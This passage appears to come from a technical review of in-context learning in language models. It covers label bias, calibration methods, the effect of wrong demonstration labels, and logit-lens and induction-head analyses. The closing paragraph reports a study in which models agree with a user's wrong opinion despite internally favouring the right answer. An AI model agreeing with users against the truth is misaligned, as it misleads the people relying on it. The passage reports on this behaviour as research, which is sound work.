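Both biases also appeared on LAMA, a set of factual prompts such as "Obama was born in". With four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's predictions repeated an answer from the prompt, when only 24.7% should have. The model overused the first demonstration's answer by 8.5 percentage points and the last one's by 16.1. Majority-label bias also helps explain why one demonstration can be worse than none. On DBPedia, the 14-way topic task, accuracy fell from 36.0% zero-shot to 25.9% one-shot, and the researchers found that such drops came from the model repeating the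 only label it had seen.

The evidence for common-word bias is weaker because it is correlational. DBPedia has equal numbers of examples for each topic, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 labels, a word's frequency on the web correlated (r = 0.67) with how often the model chose it zero-shot.

A later test suggests that word frequency isn't the real cause. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, which often got stuck on one of two label words. In 14 of these cases, one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, but the model favoured the more common word in only seven, no better than chance. The model's built-in preference was a better predictor. In 33 of 45 cases, the model got stuck on the word it already favoured without demonstrations.

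### Contextual calibration, step by step

Label bias often shifts all the probabilities towards one label but leaves the classes separable. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a high probability of being "positive", but it gave the positive reviews even higher probabilities, so raising the cutoff for a "positive" answer from 0.50 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%.

Finding the right cutoff normally takes labelled data. Contextual calibration estimates it from an input that has no content:

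1. Keep the demonstrations and format as they are, and replace the query with "N/A".
2. Read the probability of each answer word and scale these so that they add up to 1. Call the result $b_y$ for label $y$.
3. Run the real query and get its probabilities $p_y$ in the same way.
4. Divide each $p_y$ by $b_y$, scale the results to add up to 1, and pick the largest.

$$q_y = \frac{p_y / b_y}{\sum_k p_k / b_k}$$

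Suppose "N/A" gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3, and the real query gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333, which scale to about 0.39 and 0.61. The answer flips from positive to negative. With two labels, this is the same as moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7. The model found the query less positive than a blank, so the corrected answer is "negative". (The original formula ends with a softmax instead of simple scaling. That changes the corrected values but not which label wins.)

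Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three blank inputs, which were "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word. The choice of blank input affects accuracy. On film reviews with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the blank input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man".

Calibration helped most where the uncalibrated model did badly. It raised the zero-shot accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on DBPedia from 22.0% to 59.7%. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, the model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%.

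### Better estimates of the bias

Contextual calibration relies on "N/A" being a neutral input. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that "N/A" can itself be biased. Using it to calibrate GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, pushed the model's sentiment predictions towards "positive".

A neutral input can also miss a bias that comes from the subject matter. GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words. When the random words came from a set of tweets used for hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes in that set are nearly balanced. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias and measure it as

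$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big| P(y \mid \text{random English words}) - P(y \mid \text{random words from the task}) \big|$$

If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the tweets have a bias of 0.45.

Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's unlabelled texts. Each random text is as long as the average input. The method averages the label probabilities over 20 of these texts, then divides the label probabilities for the real query by that average. The words are typical of the task but, jumbled together, shouldn't favour the right answer to any particular query.

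The new method raised average macro-F1 by 20% for GPT-J across 24 datasets and by 18% for GPT-3 on a subset of them. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. On three tweet tasks with strong domain-label bias, GPT-3 scored 47.4 without calibration, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with the new method. Adding demonstrations did not help the uncalibrated model, which scored 51.5 with none and 48.0 with 16.

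Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Batch Calibration* that, on tasks that compare two texts, putting "N/A" in both the question and answer slots makes the two match, so the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other. They suspect that random words can also cause problems on these tasks by creating accidental connections with the demonstrations.

Batch calibration uses real queries instead. It takes the model's log-probability for each label, averages it over a batch of $M$ unlabelled queries, and subtracts the average:

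$$\text{corrected score}_y(x) = \log p_y(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_y(x_i)$$

With two labels, the model's answer depends only on the log-odds, which are the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". Suppose four queries have log-odds of 1.9, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1. All are above zero, so the model answers "positive" every time. Subtracting their mean, 1.0, leaves 0.9, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.9, so the last two answers change to "negative". About ten queries are enough for a good estimate of the mean, and the correction needs no extra model runs.

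Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks, using one demonstration per class and two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. These are accuracies in percent:

| Method | Small model, all 13 tasks | Large model, all 13 tasks | Small model, film reviews | Small model, question–sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 66.2 | 75.2 | 93.6 | 81.2 |
| Contextual | 62.4 | 77.8 | 95.5 | 56.9 |
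| Domain-context | 65.0 | 76.9 | 94.3 | 65.6 |
| Batch | 74.4 | 81.1 | 95.4 | 82.5 |

Batch calibration clearly performs best on average, but most of these tasks involve more than one text, where blank inputs work worst. It does no better than contextual calibration on film reviews, and it lowered the large model's score at recognising duplicate questions from 82.6% to 79.6%. The gains that Fei and colleagues report can't be compared directly with these results because the models, datasets and measures differ.

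### Calibration as a test of cause

If label bias makes accuracy vary between prompts, removing the bias should remove the variation. Any variation that remains has another cause, unless the correction missed part of the bias.

Zhao and colleagues tested five random sets of demonstrations per task, in arbitrary order and without balancing the labels. Their results therefore mix the effects of which examples were in the prompt, their order and their label counts. With four demonstrations, the standard deviations of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

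| Task | GPT-3 2.7B, before | GPT-3 2.7B, after | GPT-3 175B, before | GPT-3 175B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 8.3 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 1.3 |
| Question types (TREC) | 11.5 | 13.2 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Sentence pairs, three labels (CB) | 11.9 | 4.7 | 19.4 | 6.7 |
| Sentence pairs, two labels (RTE) | 1.4 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 10.2 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 12.8 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
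| Average | 9.4 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 3.8 |

About 60% of the spread disappeared for the largest model, so label bias was probably the main cause there, but less than 20% disappeared for the small model. Each figure comes from only five sets, so the averages are more reliable than the individual rows.

A low spread in accuracy across prompts isn't always a good sign. The small model scored 44.0% on the two-label sentence pairs, worse than guessing, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A model that keeps predicting one label gets much the same score with every prompt. Calibration can make its predictions depend on the queries, which raises both its accuracy and its spread.

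Some of the remaining variation may still be label bias that was missed by calibrating with "N/A". That seems unlikely on AG News, because when the researchers used labelled data to find the best possible correction of this form for the largest model, it did only slightly better than contextual calibration. But two of the three tasks with the most remaining variation for that model use sentence pairs, for which Zhou and colleagues found blank inputs unreliable. They report that the order of the demonstrations made little difference to PaLM 2 on RTE after batch calibration. Lu and colleagues still saw large order effects in GPT-2 after calibration, but they had used contextual calibration.

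Guo and Yuan show how much the choice of correction can change the conclusion. They tested 86 combinations of model and label words, each with eight demonstrations. In 45 of them, the model collapsed, giving one label to at least 80% of the queries. Contextual calibration repaired only 16 of these. Batch calibration balanced the predictions in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36.

Subtracting the average always leaves some scores above zero and some below, so it almost guarantees a more even split between labels. Guo and Yuan treat the more even split in all 45 cases as proof of a bias that ignores the query, but the 36 cases in which accuracy was restored are better evidence. In those cases, the model had been distinguishing the queries, and a constant bias had hidden this. In the other nine, the corrected scores contained no information about the query, so something else had gone wrong.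 A researcher who tried only contextual calibration would have blamed another cause in 29 cases instead of nine.

Three of the five models were diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several steps instead of generating text from left to right. Guo and Yuan pool all five in these counts, so the proportions may differ for ordinary left-to-right models.

### Label bias in newer models

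Instruction tuning did not remove label bias from OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 family. Fei and colleagues found that it scored 58.5 on the three tweet tasks without calibration and 71.9 with domain-context calibration.

More recent models have the problem too, even when the prompt is balanced. Guo and Yuan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations with alternating labels, and it collapsed on 13 of the 18 pairs of label words that they could score. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, from 2026, collapsed on 7 of 20. When the labels were "positive" and "negative", the two models answered "positive" for 91% and 88% of film reviews, half of which were negative. Neither majority-label bias nor recency bias can explain this, because the prompt had four of each label and the last one was "negative".

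The label words themselves greatly affect how often a model chooses each class. Guo and Yuan kept the same film reviews and changed only the names of the two classes. With "strong" for favourable reviews and "weak" for unfavourable ones, Llama 3 chose "strong" 59% of the time. With "kind" and "cruel", it chose "kind" 99% of the time.

The order of the examples still matters for some label pairs. With "ancient" and "modern", Llama 3 answered "ancient" for 98% of reviews when the examples alternated between the two labels. When all the "ancient" examples came first and the "modern" ones last, all five models mostly answered "modern", which is consistent with recency bias.

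These results all come from one prompt template, and the exact counts may not hold for others. Sclar and colleagues showed that changing a prompt's format can substantially change accuracy.

Majority-label bias can also affect a model that grades other models' answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B decide whether answers to questions about videos were correct. They don't say whether they used the instruction-tuned version. Each prompt had four demonstrations with "yes" or "no" verdicts, and the answers being judged stayed the same throughout.

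| "Yes" verdicts among the four demonstrations | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human annotators | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three "yes" verdicts inflated the scores by 20 to 30 points, but three "no" verdicts did not lower them. On NExT-QA, the judge with mostly "yes" examples wrongly accepted 66 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

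Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "yes", so demonstrations with "yes" verdicts affect it more. Their results give this little support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as the human annotators did. Also, only one set of demonstrations had three "yes" verdicts, and its mix of question types was different. Prompts with a single demonstration showed a weaker effect in the same direction, with acceptance 5 to 7 points higher on average after a "yes" example than after a "no". The researchers recommend balancing the verdicts or calibrating the judge, but they did not test calibration.

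Evidence for label bias in newer models is therefore fairly good at around 8 billion parameters. Neither study tested a large commercial system.

### Where calibration doesn't work

All these methods need the probability of every permitted answer. If a service returns only text, a user can't apply them directly.

Bias is harder to correct in free-form answers because there is no short list of labels to adjust. Zhao and colleagues adjusted only the first token of such answers, reasoning that the rest was usually almost certain once the first was fixed. For the largest GPT-3 on LAMA, this raised zero-shot accuracy from 23.5% to 30.1% but made no real difference with four demonstrations (62.0% before, 61.8% after). Models can also favour a fixed label for its length when labels are several tokens long. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adjusting each label's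 probability for its length before calibrating.

Batch calibration works poorly when one class is much more common among the queries. Suppose the log-odds of every positive query are $s$ above the model's bias and those of every negative query are $s$ below it. If 90% of the queries are positive, the mean over all queries is $0.8s$ above the bias. Subtracting this mean leaves the positives only $0.2s$ above zero and the negatives $1.8s$ below. Real scores are noisy, so many positives would fall below zero and be mislabeled. If every query were positive, the method would label roughly half of them negative.

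Zhou and colleagues offer a version that scales the average before subtracting it, using labelled examples to choose the scale. It raised average accuracy on their 13 tasks from 74.3% to 75.3%. Contextual calibration doesn't depend on the mix of queries, but it assumes that a blank input should make every label equally likely, which is also a poor starting point if 90% of real queries are positive.

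The bias depends on the prompt, so it has to be estimated again whenever the demonstrations change. If an application picks new demonstrations for every query, contextual calibration with three blank inputs takes four model runs per query instead of one. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that these repeated estimates are impractical for real-time use.

A constant correction also can't help if the model ranks the queries wrongly. If it gives negative reviews higher "positive" scores than positive ones, no cutoff will separate them properly. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that ranking errors matter most when there are many classes, and proposes a correction that can change the ranking as well as the cutoff.

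## Copying wrong answers from the examples

Wrong answers in the demonstrations can make a model rank the queries the wrong way round, which calibration can't correct. With permuted labels, for example, a model that follows the demonstrations will give its highest "positive" scores to the worst reviews. Researchers have disagreed about how readily models do this, partly because they used different kinds of wrong label. Here is how each kind might label four film reviews:

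| Labels | Favourable review | Unfavourable review | Favourable review | Unfavourable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| Random (one possible draw) | positive | positive | negative | negative |
| Half-correct | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| Permuted | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| Single label | negative | negative | negative | negative |

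Permuted labels contain a consistent rule that the model could follow. Random and half-correct labels don't.

### The dispute over label correctness

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, the largest being the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Replacing all their answers with random ones from the permitted set lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

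"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the permitted answers, the typical inputs and the format. Models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points when the labels were random English words. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.

Random labels are a mild test, because in a two-class task about half of them are correct. Min and colleagues also tried making every answer wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. On classification, it lost nearly 10 points, although it still beat its zero-shot score. In two-class tasks, sixteen wrong labels follow a consistent rule, since each is the opposite of the right one. Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions follow no such rule, because each is just another option for its own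 question.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averaging over datasets had hidden large effects. They varied the percentage $s$ of demonstrations with correct labels and fitted a straight line to the accuracy $y$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the number of points accuracy falls for each percentage-point drop in correct labels. Over 17 classification datasets it was 0.309 in the main set-up, so going from all-correct to all-wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the value for a set of hate-speech posts.

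Label bias may explain part of the hate-speech result. If nine posts in ten are harmless, reversing the labels changes most of the answers in the prompt from "not hate" to "hate", and majority-label bias would change the predictions even if the model ignored which label went with which post. Yoo and colleagues therefore balanced the labels on several lopsided datasets. The average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters.

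Many of the earlier paper's results came from the "channel" method, which was less sensitive to wrong labels. This method picks the label that makes the query's text most probable, instead of the label that is most probable after the query. Wrong labels also had less effect when the prompt described the task more fully. On datasets with slopes below 0.1, the models had classified poorly even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much.

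A second measure compares the benefit of correct labels with the benefit of having demonstrations at all:

$$\text{ground-truth label effect ratio} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

The same five-point loss from random labels can look trivial or substantial, depending on how much the demonstrations helped. Suppose a model scores 80% with correct labels and 75% with random ones. If it scores 40% zero-shot, the demonstrations with correct labels add 40 points, so the ratio is 5/40, or 0.125, and correct labels account for an eighth of the gain. If it scores 70% zero-shot, the gain is only 10 points and the ratio is 0.5.

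### Larger models follow permuted labels more

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used 16 demonstrations per class and permuted a growing share of the demonstration labels. They scored the model's answers against the original labels, so in a two-class task, accuracy well below 50% means the model has followed the permuted labels.

When all the labels in the examples were swapped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its usual answers, so it followed the swapped labels most of the time. GPT-3 models of every size fell to about 50% at worst, while Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%.

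OpenAI had not disclosed the size of text-davinci-002, which was also instruction-tuned. PaLM is better for judging the effect of size, because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, differ only in size. Instruction tuning seemed to make PaLM less likely to follow permuted labels, as the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. However, Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", where the ordinary meaning of the words couldn't interfere.

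Results varied with model size in a similar way when the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual words, with smaller models losing much more accuracy than larger ones. On RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models stayed near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it.

These findings are compatible. Random labels do limited damage because they leave the ordinary task recognisable and offer no competing rule. Permuted labels do offer one, and larger models follow it more closely, provided they can do the task at all. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that when models beat guessing with correct labels, permuting the labels usually made them do significantly worse.

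### Smaller models since 2025

Newer models of modest size are easily disrupted by permuted labels, but they often don't follow the new rule. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations and measured these results, in percent:

| Task | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, permuted labels | Answers matching the permuted label |
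|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |

On film reviews, the model followed the demonstrations about half the time. AG News has four topics, so each article has three possible wrong labels. The model chose the wrong label that the demonstrations pointed to 20.8% of the time and the other two 35.3% of the time, or about 18% each. Most of these errors look like confusion rather than copying, because the model hardly preferred the demonstrated wrong label to the others.

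Krishna Kumar's result that the models "override" the ordinary meaning of labels in exactly 0% of cases follows from how he defined the measure. He counts only answers that match both the true label and the permuted one, which are always different, so no model could score above zero. The accuracies in the table can be used as evidence instead.

Scoring can also make small models look more flexible. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) counts the permuted label as the right answer and reports that even models of about a billion parameters improve as the prompt gets longer. That improvement shows that they learn something from the permuted labels, but not that they follow them for most queries.

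Giving every example the same label has a larger effect. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters by showing them eight examples, all labelled "cat", and asking them to classify descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 0–12%, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. When software retrieves the examples, they can all have the same label by accident.

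The failure resembles majority-label bias, but contextual calibration left a gap of 40 points. Adding one correctly labelled "dog" example just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while adding it at the start had no effect. Liu recommends adding such an example as a defence. However, the test measured accuracy only on descriptions of dogs, so a model that answered "dog" to everything because of recency bias would also score 100%. The defence still needs testing on both classes.

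### Copying or confusion

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the part of the computation that makes a model repeat wrong labels. They tested 11 models, three of them instruction-tuned, with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 text-classification datasets. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations, or up to 20 for GPT-2 XL, which accepts less text.

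They measured calibrated accuracy to limit the influence of label bias. In a two-class task, an answer counts as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median probability across the dataset.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 0.15 lower with random labels, and 0.12 lower when half the labels were correct. The gap for permuted labels generally widened with longer prompts, as one would expect if each example added evidence for the wrong rule.

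A loss of accuracy could come from copying the demonstrated labels or from general confusion. Two-class tasks can't distinguish these causes, because there is only one wrong answer. With more classes, the two causes should produce different errors. For example, one toy dataset has the labels "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal", and a permuted prompt might label "tomato" and "garlic" as "sport". If the query is "beet", a confused model should answer "sport" and "animal" about equally often, while a model that follows the examples should favour "sport".

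Halawi and colleagues measured the share of answers that match the demonstrated wrong label, which they call the permuted score. They divided it by the rate expected from random guessing, which is one third when there are three labels. Averaged over nine datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J's score doubled between zero and 40 demonstrations. GPT-J also chose the demonstrated wrong label more often than the other labels. This is better evidence of copying than the doubling, which could also result from confusion, since a model that starts out accurate must make more errors of every kind as it approaches random guessing.

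This shows that the demonstrations determine which error the model makes, but it doesn't show whether the model copies the label or infers the new rule. The pattern differs from the AG News result for Llama 3.1, perhaps because GPT-J's prompts contained up to five times as many examples.

### Reading answers from the middle of the model

The logit lens, a method that nostalgebraist published in 2020, takes the running total of the layers' outputs partway through the model and turns it into word scores as if the model had finished:

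$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at the last token after layer $\ell$. LayerNorm rescales it, and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally produces the model's final scores. Softmax then converts the scores to probabilities.

Suppose that after layer 16, "plant" has a score of 3 and "sport" has 2. If those are the only two labels considered, "plant" gets 73% of the probability. If the remaining layers then raise "sport" to 4.5 and leave "plant" at 3, the share for "plant" drops to 18% and the answer changes. The logit lens can show that the switch happened after layer 16.

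With correct demonstrations, accuracy usually rose from layer to layer, while with permuted labels it rose similarly at first, then diverged and fell. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the one where the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the critical layer was between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, it was between layers 13 and 17.

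Overthinking is the name for cases where the full model does worse than its earlier layers. Under permuted labels, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 improved accuracy on all but one dataset, and stopping Llama-2-7B after layer 19 improved it on all 14. The instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern.

To find out which components caused the fall, the researchers set the output of either the attention heads, the MLPs or both to zero in the late layers. These are average accuracies in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

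| Model | Labels | Full model | No late heads | No late MLPs | No late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

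For GPT-J, removing the late heads helped almost as much as removing whole layers, and removing the MLPs did very little. So the late heads account for most of the error that late processing adds. They don't account for all the damage, because removing them still left a gap of about 17 points between correct and permuted labels.

GPT-NeoX started with a similar gap, about 16 points, but none of the removals changed its accuracy under permuted labels by more than the margin of error. Either its harmful computation happens earlier, or other components compensate for the removed late ones. The late-head explanation is convincing for GPT-J, but it may not hold for a larger model of the same general kind.

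### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues looked for a kind of induction head that finds earlier examples of the same class as the query and promotes their wrong labels. A false induction head has to meet three conditions:

- It attends mainly to the labels in the demonstrations.
- Among those labels, it favours the ones that follow inputs of the same class as the query.
- It raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

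A prefix-matching score combines the first two conditions. For head $h$ and query $x$, let $A_{\text{same}}$ be its total attention to labels after inputs of the same class as $x$, and let $A_{\text{other}}$ be its total attention to the remaining labels. With $c$ classes,

$$\text{PM}^h = A_{\text{same}} - \frac{A_{\text{other}}}{c-1}$$

For the query "beet", a head might put 50% of its attention on the labels after "tomato" and "garlic", and 20% on all the other labels. With three classes, its score would be 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4. A head that spread its attention evenly over a balanced set of labels would score zero.

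The researchers picked the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores on the toy dataset, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. Across the 14 other datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted prompts by 38.9% on average and only slightly lowered accuracy on correct prompts. Zeroing five random heads had little effect. Since the heads were chosen using one artificial task but affected many real ones, they probably do something fairly general.

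The last condition needed a separate test, which applied the logit lens to the outputs of the five heads. On average, the heads raised the permuted label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random groups of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

The ablation worked less well for inconsistent errors. When half the labels were correct and half permuted, removing the same heads reduced the gap by only 15% on average, and it made the gap slightly larger on two of the datasets that the researchers report separately. Setting a head's output to zero can also disturb later layers that normally receive it. The researchers suggest replacing the output with its average value instead, but they didn't try that.

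Accuracy on correct prompts is also a poor measure of what the model loses. When the demonstrated labels have their usual meaning, the model can get the answer from its pretraining, so losing the heads that read the labels may reduce accuracy only slightly. The loss would be easier to see in a task where the right answer depends on a rule that appears only in the prompt.

### Similar circuits in useful tasks

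Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied such a task in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. Their prompts contained sums whose answers were always one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by a query such as 3+3. A model that follows the examples should answer 7.

All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to do this to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight. The required answer never appeared as an answer in the examples, so the models couldn't get it by copying a number.

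The researchers used path patching to trace the extra step in Gemma-2 9B. They ran the model on an ordinary addition prompt and an off-by-one prompt, then copied the output of one component from the first run into the second. If the answer shifted from 7 back towards 6, that component had helped add the one.

Let $F$ be the score of 6 minus the score of 7. Suppose $F$ is 4 for the ordinary prompt and −2 for the off-by-one prompt, a difference of 6. If moving one head's output from the ordinary prompt to the off-by-one prompt raises the off-by-one prompt's $F$ by 3, to 1, that head accounts for half the difference. Of the heads the researchers single out, head 7 in layer 39 had the largest effect, at 27%.

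The resulting circuit has three steps:

1. At the "=" in a demonstration, the early layers prepare the ordinary sum. At the answer that follows, "previous token" heads look back to the "=" and register that the answer doesn't match.
2. At the last "=", function induction heads attend to the earlier answers and pass on the operation "add one".
3. Heads in the last two layers appear to combine this with the ordinary sum.

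The first two steps have the same structure as an induction circuit, but they pass on an operation instead of a word. Several heads contribute. For instance, head 7 in layer 39 promotes the number that is one higher than the input, while another head suppresses the input.

Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six main function induction heads with the outputs those heads produced on ordinary addition prompts. With 16 examples, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

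This ablation replaces the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that demonstrate ordinary addition, rather than setting them to zero, so the replacements may actively favour the ordinary sum. The experiment shows that these heads carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts, but not that the model would add normally if the heads were switched off.

Replacing the outputs of the same heads also substantially lowered accuracy on four other tasks: adding two to a sum, moving multiple-choice answers along by one letter, shifting letters in a Caesar cipher, and adding in base 8. Some accuracy remained on the Caesar cipher and multiple-choice tasks, so other components must contribute there.

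Base-8 addition is the most practical of these examples, but the model didn't really learn it. In base 8, 60+16 is 76, as in ordinary arithmetic, but 25+16 is 43 instead of 41, and 13+35 is 50 instead of 48. With 32 examples in the prompt, Gemma-2 correctly answered 93% of sums like 60+16, but only 14% of sums like 25+16 and 16% of sums like 13+35. The heads seem to supply a crude "add two", which the model doesn't reliably apply to the right sums.

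Users often want a model to follow an unusual rule in the prompt. For example, a company may use a familiar word for an unfamiliar category, and the model then has to follow the examples rather than its usual associations.

Nobody has shown that GPT-J's false induction heads and Gemma's function induction heads do the same thing, but removing late heads indiscriminately could still cause problems. In Llama 2 7B, Ye and colleagues found function induction heads in layers 29 to 31, well after the critical layers that Halawi and colleagues found in the same model. Removing all the late heads would therefore remove the function induction heads too.

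Removing fewer heads may do less harm, because Yin and Steinhardt found that the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads grows as more of each are ablated. The damage also varies by model. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that removing the heads that copy individual tokens did not affect Llama-2-7B's accuracy at giving synonyms, but harmed Pythia's performance on synonyms, antonyms and translation. A useful next test would be to remove false induction heads and see whether the model can still learn new labels such as "foo" and "bar".

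### When the right answer is present but not given

The results of Halawi and colleagues only partly support their conjecture that the model represents the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. Under permuted labels, the first 16 layers of GPT-J gave the right answer 47.7% of the time and the full model 37.4%, so the later layers lowered accuracy by about ten points overall. But the first 16 layers scored 64.0% with correct labels. The wrong labels had therefore already lowered accuracy by 16 points at that stage, and for many queries the later layers had no right answer to override.

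The logit lens gives stronger evidence than a probe, which is a separate classifier trained to find information in a model's vectors. A probe may pick up information the model never uses. The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to the vector, so the answer it finds is at least in a form that could affect the output. That answer might still be a partial result that later layers would normally revise.

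Two further results complicate the idea of a hidden right answer. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" and permuted those, the middle layers were no longer more accurate than chance. These layers therefore seem to hold the answer suggested by the label words' ordinary meaning. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets even when the demonstrations were correct, so late layers do some harm even without false examples.

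Label bias can also make a model seem to know more than it outputs. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a logic task on which a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 50%. The model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid conclusions from invalid ones quite well, but were shifted so far towards "yes" that it always gave that answer. Moving the cutoff raised accuracy to 81%. The right answer was already available in the output scores, without looking inside the model. Halawi and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using calibrated accuracy.

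This problem is more serious for Liu, who found the right answer in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B nearly 100% of the time before it disappeared under the single-label prompt. That test again counted only descriptions of dogs, so middle layers that favoured "dog" for every input would produce the same figure. Accuracy also fell to 49% by the final layer when the labels were balanced, so a late decline wasn't specific to the single-label prompt.

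Liu found causal evidence by moving attention outputs from a correctly labelled prompt into the misleading one. Doing this at three layers of Pythia-1B restored 98% of the lost probability of "dog". But switching off the heads that most strongly promoted the wrong label did not fix the error, and it lowered accuracy when the labels were balanced. Information from a correctly labelled prompt can repair an answer even when no small group of heads is solely responsible for the mistake.

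In the same paper, Liu argues that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers. When the labels were nonsense words, "dog" had a probability of less than 0.2%, which Liu takes as a sign that the labels overrode the meaning. However, in a related four-way version of the task, the correct animal had an average probability of 0.2% or less even without demonstrations. The nonsense labels may therefore have failed to make "dog" a likely output, rather than suppressed an answer that was already likely.

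It is unclear whether late overriding happens in large models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used the logit lens on a different problem, in which a user states a wrong opinion and the model agrees. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, support for the right answer peaked and then fell in the late layers, although Mistral's peak came 94% of the way through its layers. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such decline. The three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

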